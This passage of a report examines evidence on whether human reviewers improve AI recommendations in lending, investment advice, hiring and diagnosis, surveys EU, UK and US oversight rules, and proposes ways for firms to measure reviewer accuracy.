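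Recruiters using the 85% AI were right only 74% of the time, although accepting every recommendation would have made them right 85% of the time. They must have rejected at least 11 correct recommendations per 100, plus one more for every error they caught. Recruiters whose instructions described the AI as almost always correct still lost about 14 points by overriding it. Most of the harm came from recruiters overriding correct recommendations, even though the experiment is famous for showing that people stop paying attention when they rely on AI.

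Experience did not prevent this. The near-perfect AI raised accuracy by 11 points among recruiters with considerable experience and by 17 points among the rest, though chance could explain the difference. (The 53% in the table is oddly low. Recruiters who ignored the 75% AI completely would have agreed with it about 61% of the time if their errors were unrelated to the AI's, so the follow rates may not measure simple agreement.)

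### Overriding correct output

Professionals override good AI output for several reasons. Yang and colleagues cite studies in which doctors, judges and supply chain workers often discounted an AI's advice. Some people lose patience with an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and some see it as a threat to their authority. Lending staff may also have their own reasons to approve a loan.

*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending that compared an algorithm with human underwriters, who decide whether to grant a loan and on what terms. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on riskier and more complex ones. The gap was also wider at thresholds where the underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's.

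The savings bank's customers followed the banker's advice more than the AI's mainly on loans with high risk ratings. If the car lending result carries over to hybrid advice, customers place the most extra trust in a human where human judgement is weakest. However, the underwriters made their decisions in place of the algorithm, and might have done better if they had seen its output.

### Banking professionals and a biased AI

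In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) gave professionals an AI with a known flaw. In summer 2023, 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany each chose between two applicants 12 times. In the lending version, each applicant was a real person who had earlier received money in an experiment and decided how much to pay back. The professionals' pay depended on how much their chosen applicant had returned.

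Some participants made these choices alone. Others had help from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, or from a "fair" AI that left both out. The generic AI strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed both AIs equally often, so the warning made no detectable difference. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concludes in its own account of the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

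But participants did not follow either AI very much. They chose the AI's preferred applicant about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In an earlier account, the EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Gaudeul and colleagues found both kinds of failure: the generic AI pushed people's choices toward its bias, and people overrode the fair AI when it conflicted with their own preferences. Germans preferred German applicants and Italians preferred Italian ones, and the fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

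A discriminatory recommendation can still be an accurate forecast. During training, the generic lending model correctly predicted repayment for 92% of applicants, compared with 85% for the fair model. Participants who followed the generic model may therefore have been protecting their pay, and in later workshops participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The experiment shows that professionals may not stop a bias even after someone points it out to them. It is weaker evidence about whether they would notice an incorrect forecast of default, which they would have good reason to correct.

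### When a person and an AI do better together

Human-AI complementarity means that a person and an AI are more accurate together than either is alone. This requires them to make different mistakes and to have some way to tell which of them is right in each case, which is the harder condition to meet.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected answers from more than 420 lay people and from the language model GPT-5 mini on questions that ranged from science to spotting deception. The AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority human answer was right 49.9% of the time. On 8.9% of the questions, the people were right and the AI was wrong. Using the human answers for only those questions would have raised accuracy to about 78%. When the researchers chose between the human and AI answers based on stated confidence, their best method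 reached 69.3%. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to when people should take over.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the AI was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Where the AI's first answer was right, the help raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points (*p* = 0.006). Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and could be due to chance (*p* = 0.213). People with AI help did better mainly by adopting its correct answers, and much less by catching its mistakes.

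The researchers call this overreliance, but people did not become less accurate on the questions the AI got wrong. If anything, they improved slightly, perhaps because the second suggestion was sometimes right. The two gains also may not really differ. Judging from the p-values, a 12-point gap between them would arise by chance about one time in nine. The experiment does show that a reviewer's overall accuracy can rise by ten points without any clear improvement at catching errors, which is what a bank employs a reviewer to do.

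*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reported better results. An AI and online workers checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini for factual accuracy. The AI was right 87.7% of the time overall, but only 60.5% of the time on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. The workers' majority verdict was right on 71.3% of those 280. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people also saw evidence that the AI had found online.

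| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening job applicants (Dell'Acqua, 85% AI) | 72% | 85% | 74% | A recruiter, every time |
| Checking facts (Jain and colleagues) | 81% | 88% | 91% | People when the AI is unsure, otherwise the AI |
| Mixed questions (Xu and colleagues) | 50% | 69% | 69% | Usually the AI, sometimes people |

The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the results suggest that giving a person the final say on everything can waste a good AI. Some lenders already divide the work. HIIG, a German institute for research on the internet and society, describes a traffic light system in consumer lending. Green means approval, red means rejection, and yellow means the system's recommendation is unclear, so staff forward the case to risk analysts.

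This system's weakness is that nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. In Jain and colleagues' data, the AI made about 236 errors, of which only about 111 were among the 280 sentences that people decided. More than half of its errors therefore never reached a person, even though its confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. A customer who hears that a bank's analysts review its loan advice might not realise that the analysts see only the yellow cases.

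Trained professionals can also gain little from AI, even when they see every case. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. They agreed with a panel of experts 90.09% of the time without AI and 90.61% with it, so the AI removed about one error in 19. Radiologists who were less accurate without AI gained more from it. Among those of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy also gained more, perhaps because they knew better when to defer to the AI. Both associations were modest, with a typical difference between radiologists in either measure corresponding to a difference in gain of under 0.7 points.

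### Information the AI lacks

A reviewer can improve on the AI more easily if they know something it doesn't, because otherwise they can only do so by interpreting the same facts better. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested this in *Machine + Man* with 428 American firms that sold goods to other businesses on credit. An AI-based service recommended how much credit each customer should get. The researchers gave a random half of the firms a slider for adjusting the recommendation to reflect their "expertise and private information".

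The firms with the slider departed further from the AI's recommendations. Over the next two months, the share of credit that their customers failed to pay on time fell by 13% more than at the other firms. The improvement came mainly from customers that were private companies with no social media accounts, about which the AI had little information. For public companies, and for private ones that used social media, the extra discretion made no clear difference.

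The slider made payment worse among customers that several suppliers were competing for. This may have been deliberate, since the firms with the slider also had a larger increase in orders and might have accepted more risk to win business. A bank adviser with a sales target could also accept more risk to make a sale, but the client would bear that risk.

The experiment has some limits. It compared more discretion with less, since the other firms could also depart from the AI's recommendations. "Default" meant a late payment, which is much milder than never repaying. Costello also sat on the advisory board of the company that provided the credit scores.

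More recent data are consistent with this. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a small-business lender whose loan officers decide after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used more soft information, such as the reason for a lawsuit or a cash-flow gap. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. The researchers did not assign information to officers at random, so those who gathered more may have been better in other ways.

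The savings bank's bankers had little chance to help in this way because they had only the seven facts that the AI used and made recommendations for a typical customer. A banker who knows a client's plans could add much more by catching advice that suits the average customer but not that client. Accuracy at predicting defaults would not measure that contribution.

### Judging first, with time to check

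*Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people are less likely to over-rely on AI if they have to decide before seeing its answer. Deciding first makes them think about the case, and they can then look more closely wherever they disagree with the AI. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may look only for reasons to agree with it.

The savings bank's bankers made their own judgments before seeing the AI's advice, but their review brought no detectable improvement. An independent opinion is useful only if it contains something the AI has missed. Committing to an answer may also make people stick to it when the AI is right, so a bank that introduces this step could end up accepting less of the AI's wrong advice but rejecting more of its correct advice.

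ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically. This is the most direct evidence that a lender can improve human review by changing how its staff approach the AI. Such encouragement may work less well for staff like Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who already rejected too many correct recommendations.

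Reviewers also have limited time. The savings bank's bankers averaged about ten minutes for twenty recommendations, or roughly 30 seconds each. That may be enough to compare an interest rate with a risk rating, but it is hardly enough to investigate a borrower. Extra time helps only if reviewers use it to check the AI's advice. On tedious questions, Xu and colleagues' participants tended to use the AI's suggestion as a shortcut instead of verifying it.

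A firm can make checking quicker by changing what the reviewer sees. Jain and colleagues compared several displays on sentences where their AI was unsure. When the AI was right, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict together were right 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people with no help. But when the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help. Showing people only the search results and selected quotations raised their accuracy to 79.3% when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help).

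A lender could try something similar by showing reviewers the income records and payment history behind a risk rating before the rating itself. No experiment described here has tested this on loans, and the benefit might not last. When Jain and colleagues later retested the same pool of workers, the workers' accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than working alone.

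## What the rules require of human oversight

A bank may have an employee review its AI's advice before it reaches customers partly for legal reasons, whether or not the review makes the advice more accurate. European, British and American rules all hold firms responsible for the advice they give. None sets a minimum accuracy for reviewers, and none clearly requires firms to check whether their reviewers correct more errors than they introduce.

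### Decisions based solely on automation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on people. A firm can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their side and ask for a human to intervene.

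The restriction covers only decisions based "solely" on automation, so a firm might try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the system produces. European data protection authorities rejected this in their 2018 guidelines, writing that oversight must be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency to show her its data and erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that the lenders,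 not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its method to the woman, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally wouldn't know how the score worked.

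The ruling therefore depends on how lenders behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A bank whose advisers approve nearly everything its own AI recommends might face a similar argument. It is unclear whether a court would accept it, because the Court was partly concerned with a gap between two companies, and a bank can explain a system it runs itself.

How closely people follow a system is also a poor measure of how much they improve its advice. The savings bank's bankers clearly did not approve recommendations automatically, but their changes did not make the advice more accurate. Suppose reviewers at another bank override only two recommendations in 100, and both recommendations were wrong. The reviewers improve the advice, but someone who saw only their 98% agreement rate might conclude that the AI was deciding alone.

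Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply to most investment advice, because the customer makes the final decision. It is more likely to apply when a system decides whether someone gets a loan, or perhaps when it trades on a client's behalf. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation when the EU amended its AI Act in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

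### The AI Act and automation bias

The EU's AI Act imposes its most demanding duties on "high-risk" systems. One of these duties is human oversight, and the law explicitly recognises that overseers may trust the system too much. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people who do this must be able to:

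- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- interrupt the system.

These requirements mostly concern what the overseer is able to do. A reviewer with training on automation bias and an override button could meet all of them and still approve bad recommendations. Awareness may not help much, since the banking and recruitment professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues warned about a discriminatory AI followed it as often as a fair one. Another article of the Act requires firms that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it sets no standard for their decisions.

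The word "effectively" could support a stricter reading. If a firm's records showed that its reviewers made the system's output worse, the firm would find it hard to argue that they were overseeing it effectively. But the article doesn't require firms to collect such records, and it requires oversight measures to be in proportion to the risk.

### Why most investment advice is outside the high-risk rules

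The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness and systems that assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance. Investment advice is not on the list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation, treat loans, mortgages and bank accounts as essential services, but not buying shares and other securities. They also exclude from the credit category systems that assess whether a product suits a customer, provided those systems play no part in judging creditworthiness.

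The same prediction from the savings bank's AI can fall on either side of this boundary, depending on how it is used. If a lender used the AI's default estimates to decide who gets a loan, it would be evaluating people's creditworthiness, so the system would probably count as high-risk. Human oversight would then be meant mainly to protect borrowers. It might also benefit people deciding whether to invest in those loans, but the Act wouldn't classify the system as high-risk to protect investors.

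Pensions may be another exception. The draft counts personal pension products as life or health insurance when they can significantly affect someone's livelihood in old age. A system that assesses a person's risk or sets the price for such a product could therefore be high-risk, but one that only recommends a pension fund probably would not be.

A firm can't avoid the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer. The European Commission writes that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because classification depends on what the system is for. A provider can claim an exemption for some minor tasks, such as preparatory work, and the reviewer's role may help show that the task is minor. But systems that profile people are never exempt, and credit scoring usually involves profiling.

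Even for credit scoring, the oversight duty is not yet in force. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed it to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Most private lenders' systems on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit model without its human review ever having to meet Article 14.

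The same amendment weakened a duty that applies to investment firms as well as lenders. Firms previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, so a firm may give some training to an adviser who reviews AI recommendations without having to show that the training was enough.

Customers must still be told when they are dealing directly with an AI, such as a bank's chatbot. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the delay does not cover this duty. The duty doesn't require the bank to explain what an employee did with the chatbot's advice.

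### Suitability and the firm's responsibility

The main protection for investment customers in the EU is the MiFID II rules. A firm that gives investment advice must collect information about the client's knowledge, finances and goals, and recommend only what suits the client. Using an automated system does not reduce this responsibility, so the firm can't blame the software if an adviser passes on an unsuitable AI recommendation.

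The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, explained how these rules apply to AI in *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). ESMA holds a firm's management responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them, even when staff use a public chatbot without their managers' knowledge. An adviser who privately asks ChatGPT which fund to recommend therefore creates a risk for the firm.

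ESMA warns that firms and clients may rely too much on AI. It expects firms to test their algorithms for accuracy, fairness and reliability, including under extreme market conditions, and to keep records of the data, the algorithms and how decisions were made. Firms should also check information before it goes into an AI system, and run regular after-the-fact checks on any process that delivers information to clients, directly or indirectly, through AI.

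Those later checks could cover human reviewers, since an adviser who passes on an AI's recommendation is part of such a process. But ESMA discusses testing the AI in detail, while for staff it discusses only training. A firm could follow this guidance and know how accurate its AI is without knowing whether its advisers make the advice better or worse.

ESMA also expects firms to be open about the role of AI in investment decisions in terms that are clear, fair and not misleading. In separate suitability guidelines, it asks firms that offer automated advice to explain the exact extent of human involvement. This is closer to telling customers what the human did, but a firm could comply by writing that "an adviser reviews every recommendation". A customer who reads that may rely on the advice more without knowing whether the adviser's changes are usually right.

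Claims about the benefits of review carry more legal risk. Customers in the savings bank experiment read that a banker makes the assessment more accurate. If a firm told paying clients the same thing and its own files showed no improvement, it could have trouble showing that the claim was not misleading.

### The United Kingdom

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, said in September 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. Under its Consumer Duty, firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and monitor whether customers get them. Senior managers are personally accountable for the parts of the business they run, and customers can take complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order a firm to pay compensation.

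Monitoring outcomes is closer to a test of performance than anything in Article 14. However, it measures the whole service, so better results after a firm adds an adviser could come from greater reliance alone.

Since April 2026, British firms with the FCA's permission have also been able to offer "targeted support", suggesting a product or action to a group of people with similar circumstances. For example, a pension provider could suggest that customers who seem likely to run out of money withdraw it more slowly. This isn't individual advice, and a firm can define the groups and suggestions in advance. The most important human judgement may therefore come long before the customer sees anything, and a person who checks each message may have little left to correct.

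British data protection law is clearer than the GDPR about nominal reviewers. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and firms must consider how far profiling determined the result. But this test, like the SCHUFA ruling, concerns how much influence the reviewer had, and an influential reviewer can still make decisions worse.

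### The United States

American regulators also apply general rules to AI. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, reminded firms in 2024 that its rules, including the duty to supervise staff, apply to AI as they do to any other tool. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed special rules in 2023 on conflicts of interest in the use of predictive technology, but withdrew them in June 2025.

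Under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, brokers need a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in the customer's best interest. The rule applies to the individual representative as well as the firm, so an employee who forwards an AI's recommendation without understanding it can be personally at fault. Investment advisers, whom the SEC regulates separately, have a fiduciary duty to put their clients' interests first.

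This gives American representatives a personal reason to check the AI's advice, which should make them more careful, according to Dell'Acqua's model. It could also make them too cautious. Clients rarely notice gains they missed, so a representative is less likely to face a complaint for overriding a good recommendation to buy than for approving a bad one.

SEC staff guidance from 2017 suggests that automated advisers tell clients how involved humans are in overseeing their accounts. Like ESMA's guidelines, it addresses the extent of that involvement but not its results.

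| Rules | Who is responsible | Must the firm test the reviewer's effectiveness? | Must the customer learn what the human did? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The company that makes the automated decision | No, but involvement must be meaningful | No, though they can ask about the logic of an automated decision |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider for design, the user firm for oversight | Not explicitly, but effective oversight must be possible | No |
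| MiFID II | The investment firm | Not separately from the advice process | The extent of involvement in automated advice, under ESMA's guidelines |
| UK financial rules | The firm, and senior managers for their areas | Not separately from customer outcomes | No specific duty |
| US financial rules | The firm, and the broker's representative | Not separately from supervision | The extent of involvement in automated advice, under SEC staff guidance |

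### Why require a person at all?

The SCHUFA case illustrates one reason for requiring human oversight. The agency told the woman that lenders made the decisions, but the lenders couldn't explain the score. Someone with access to the reasons and the power to change the result could have checked whether the entries she disputed were wrong. Her right to contest the decision would mean little if the only response were to rerun the same data through the same system.

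A person who handles an objection is also better placed to improve on the AI than one who routinely approves its output, because the customer can supply facts the system lacked, such as a debt they have already repaid. Human judgement seems to help most when it adds such information. A bank could therefore have good reason to employ people for appeals even if reviewing every case added nothing.

This argument is weaker for investment advice. Unlike someone refused a loan, who knows that something has gone wrong, a customer with an overpriced fund may never find out. Redress that starts with a complaint will miss many of these customers, so firms need to look for bad advice themselves.

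### Green's objection

Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people to catch errors and biases that research shows people often miss. Such policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable, so officials can adopt systems they would otherwise have had to reject. When a system fails, the officials and the company that sold it can blame the employee who was supposed to be watching.

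If the law requires a reviewer who doesn't improve the advice, the review may still make customers more willing to follow it. The savings bank's customers followed advice more when they knew a banker had taken part. Green wrote about governments, whose decisions people often can't refuse. A bank's customers can ignore its advice or go elsewhere, which should make a poor system less dangerous, but they have less reason to leave if they trust the review.

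A better reply to Green's objection is that adding a reviewer does not always excuse a firm from its other duties. Under MiFID II, the firm remains responsible for unsuitable advice regardless of who reviewed it. The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be accurate and well documented, and the European Commission says that adding a person does not remove these duties. Green's objection applies more directly to Article 22 of the GDPR, where meaningful human involvement can exempt a decision from the restriction on solely automated decisions.

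Defenders of oversight can also point to appeals and accountability, which are worth having even if reviewers catch few errors. Those benefits justify giving customers someone to complain to, but not telling them that review makes the advice more accurate.

Green wants government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to provide evidence that any human oversight they plan will work, and to submit both to public review before they adopt the system. A version for banks could require a firm to show that human review works before relying on it as a safeguard or advertising it to customers. Gathering this evidence would cost money, and a small firm might have too few cases to measure its reviewers precisely. Regulators could reduce the burden by accepting pooled results from firms that use the same system.

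For high-risk systems in the EU, technical standards could introduce such a requirement without a new law, because a system that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, only one of these standards, on how providers manage quality, had been published by then. The others were still in development.

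## Checks that show whether human review adds accuracy

Until such standards exist, a firm that wants to know whether its reviewers improve the AI's advice has to measure their effect. Having a reviewer is not enough, because the reviewer may accept the AI's output without thinking about it. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes a hiring process in which a manager weighs up one candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another with a click, without considering the application, because an automated process produced a low score.

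Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as effective when it makes harm less frequent and less severe. They warn that the mere presence of overseers can create an illusion of control. In their framework, people can reduce harm by taking over when the system fails, catching its errors or, most ambitiously, working with it to do better than either would alone.

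### Accuracy after review

Suppose the AI is right with probability *p*. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *r* of its right recommendations. Then

accuracy after review = *p* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*) × *c*.

The first term counts the right recommendations that the reviewer leaves alone, and the second counts the errors that the reviewer corrects.

| AI's accuracy (*p*) | Errors corrected (*c*) | Right recommendations overridden (*r*) | Accuracy after review |
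|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 10% | 72% |
| 70% | 30% | 15% | 68.5% |
| 95% | 30% | 5% | 91.75% |

The reviewer in the last row wrongly overrides the AI half as often as the reviewer in the first row, but still lowers accuracy by more than three percentage points. Out of every 10,000 recommendations, this reviewer corrects 150 of the AI's 500 errors but replaces 475 of its 9,500 right answers with wrong ones.

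Review adds accuracy only if *r*, the share of correct advice that the reviewer makes wrong, is smaller than *c* × (1 − *p*) / *p*, where *c* is the share of errors the reviewer corrects and *p* is the AI's accuracy. For a reviewer who corrects 30% of errors, that limit is 12.9% when the AI is 70% accurate, 5.3% at 85% and 1.6% at 95%. Reviewers therefore need to be more selective about overriding a more accurate AI. A reviewer who improves the advice today could make it worse after the bank upgrades its AI, even if they work the same way, so a bank should repeat its checks after each major update.

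The rule for the savings bank's bankers is that more than half of overrides must be right. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that this rule holds whenever the AI is more accurate than the person and the final decision keeps any answer they agree on.

They also analysed seven sets of clinical data in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then decided. The combination beat both the clinicians alone and the AI alone in three of the seven. The table shows three examples, calculated from the published counts.

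| Task | AI alone | AI's errors corrected | Right AI answers overridden | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 80% | 66% | 20% | 77% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 80% | 63% | 10% | 84% |
| Colorectal lesions | 73% | 42% | 5% | 80% |

The radiologists who read knee scans corrected the largest share of errors, but they were the only one of the three groups that ended up less accurate than the AI.

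Campagner and colleagues blame such failures on a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. In the knee scans, the problem seems instead to be that the radiologists seldom let the AI correct them. When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 202 times and changed it 21 times. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their answer 238 times and changed it only 46 times.

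### Five ways to check a reviewer

| Check | What it measures | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting known errors in the review queue | The share of errors caught | Time spent on cases that help no customer | Planted errors may differ from real ones |
| Blind second review of a sample | Missed errors and wrong overrides | A second expert's time | Both reviewers may make the same mistake |
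| Recording the reviewer's judgement before showing the AI's | Whether the AI changes the reviewer's mind for better or worse | Extra time on every case | Reviewers may cling to their first answer |
| Tracking overrides | The share of overrides that were right | Good records and a wait for results | It misses errors that reviewers let through |
| Monitoring complaints and outcomes | Harm that reached customers | Little for complaints, years of data for outcomes | Market movements hide the quality of the advice |

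Airports have planted fake threats in baggage scans since the 1990s. According to *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)* (2020), the basic technique superimposes an X-ray image of a threat on the scan of a real bag. *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (2016) explains that this can train screeners, assess them and expose them to threats they rarely see. A bank could similarly take past loans with known outcomes, replace some of the AI's correct recommendations with wrong ones and slip these cases into the reviewers' queue. It would need a reliable way to keep them from reaching customers.

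Recent tests of AI systems that review scientific papers show how to check reviewers with planted errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors, ten per paper, but did not measure false alarms, so a reviewer who objected to everything would have had a perfect score. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) included a clean copy of each paper to measure false alarms, and spread twelve errors over three other copies so that no copy had unusually many. A bank should likewise keep planted errors rare, since reviewers who keep finding mistakes may start to look harder than usual. Planting errors may also measure attention without improving it. The 2020 review of threat projection cites a study of video surveillance in which inserted targets did not help operators detect significant events.

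### How many cases a bank needs

To estimate the share of errors caught to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, a bank needs about

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96 known errors.

Here 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence, and 0.5 is the catch rate at which the uncertainty is greatest. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, finding 96 natural errors takes about 1,920 ordinary cases with known answers, and planting errors avoids most of that work.

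The bank must also measure how often reviewers override right recommendations, and much more precisely than how often they correct wrong ones. If the AI is 95% accurate and a reviewer corrects 30% of its errors, review lowers accuracy once the reviewer overrides more than 1.6% of right recommendations, so a margin of error of ten points would be useless. The 1,920 ordinary cases would include 1,824 right recommendations, enough to measure an override rate of 5% to within about one point and to show that the reviewer in the last row of the first table lowers accuracy.

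These numbers are for a whole team. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only an AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. Some of the 24 were probably lucky, but a bank that checks only the team average could miss a few reviewers worth keeping among many who make the advice worse. To measure each of 20 reviewers to within ten percentage points, the bank would need 1,920 planted errors.

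### Second opinions and first judgements

When a question has no later outcome to check against, such as whether advice suits a client, a bank can ask a second expert to judge a sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's. Berger and colleagues studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently, and a second person decides if they disagree. In a simulation using recorded judgements from their ten datasets, the procedure was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who saw the AI's advice, and it required a second person in 20% to 49% of cases.

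However, on the cases the AI got wrong, the procedure did about 12 points worse than people with AI advice. People and the AI tended to make the same mistakes, so when the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. A bank that treated its second reviewers' answers as correct would therefore count many of the AI's errors as right. The procedure can also be less accurate than a very accurate AI alone. If people were right 75% of the time, the AI was right 95% of the time, and their errors were unrelated, the procedure would be right about 92% of the time.

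Comparing reviewers' final answers with the judgements they recorded before seeing the AI's output shows what the AI adds. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer. It was 48.8% after they saw the explanation, even though the explanation made them more confident.

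A judgement made after seeing the AI's answer is also a poor substitute for an independent one. On the questions where Xu and colleagues' AI had the lowest confidence, people who saw its output adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

### Overrides, complaints and outcomes

Tracking overrides is the cheapest direct test, but requiring more than half of them to be right makes sense only if all errors cost the same. For the €100 loan that either earns €10 or loses everything, changing "invest" to "decline" breaks even if 9% of such overrides are right, while changing "decline" to "invest" requires 91%. A bank should therefore count the two kinds separately.

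Collecting enough overrides may take a while. Measuring the share that are right to within ten percentage points again takes about 96 overrides. The savings bank's bankers disagreed with the AI on 30% of recommendations, so they would need 320 cases, but a team that overrides 2% would need 4,800. If a lender's reviewer turns down a borrower, nobody learns whether the borrower would have repaid, whereas an investment firm can usually calculate what a rejected recommendation would have earned.

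Complaints depend heavily on luck. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine investing part of a €100,000 inheritance through an online bank's adviser. Half then read that the investment had gained 10% a year for five years, and the other half read that it had lost 3% a year. Although the text attributed the result to both the market and the adviser's strategy, participants rated the successful adviser's dependability at 4.91 out of 7 and the unsuccessful one's at 3.42. A bank could therefore receive few complaints about poor advice when the market rises and many about good advice when it falls. Comparing the returns on the reviewed advice with what the AI's original recommendations would have earned over the same period removes much of this problem.

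Someone other than the reviewer should carry out these checks. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Real-time overseers check individual outputs, systemic overseers look for patterns across many cases and change how the work is done, and compliance overseers enforce rules and contracts. A banker who reviews a loan recommendation is doing real-time oversight, while someone who measures the banker's overrides is doing systemic oversight. When the researchers applied their framework to hiring, they found that two people with formal oversight roles might each leave the responsibility to the other. A bank should therefore name one person who can retrain reviewers, restrict their overrides or end the review if it lowers accuracy.

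### Telling customers what the human checked

Customers who read "An adviser reviewed this recommendation" have to guess what the adviser did. A more useful statement would be "An adviser confirmed your income and when you will need the money, but did not check the AI's estimate of risk." Customers would then know which mistakes the adviser could have caught.

It is uncertain whether such precision would change what customers do. Tausch and colleagues gave three groups different descriptions of their robo-adviser, an automated investment service. One group read nothing about quality checks. Another read that TÜV, a German certification agency, had confirmed that the adviser followed proper processes, though not that it worked correctly. The third read that the adviser had passed formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified for every possible input. The proof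 covered whether the adviser respected clients' risk preferences and goals.

| Adviser | Average amount invested | Trust (1 to 5) | Feeling of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information | €51,673 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| AI, certified | €54,454 | 3.06 | 3.16 |
| AI, formally verified | €56,020 | 3.04 | 3.30 |
| Certified human | €59,696 | 3.27 | 3.25 |

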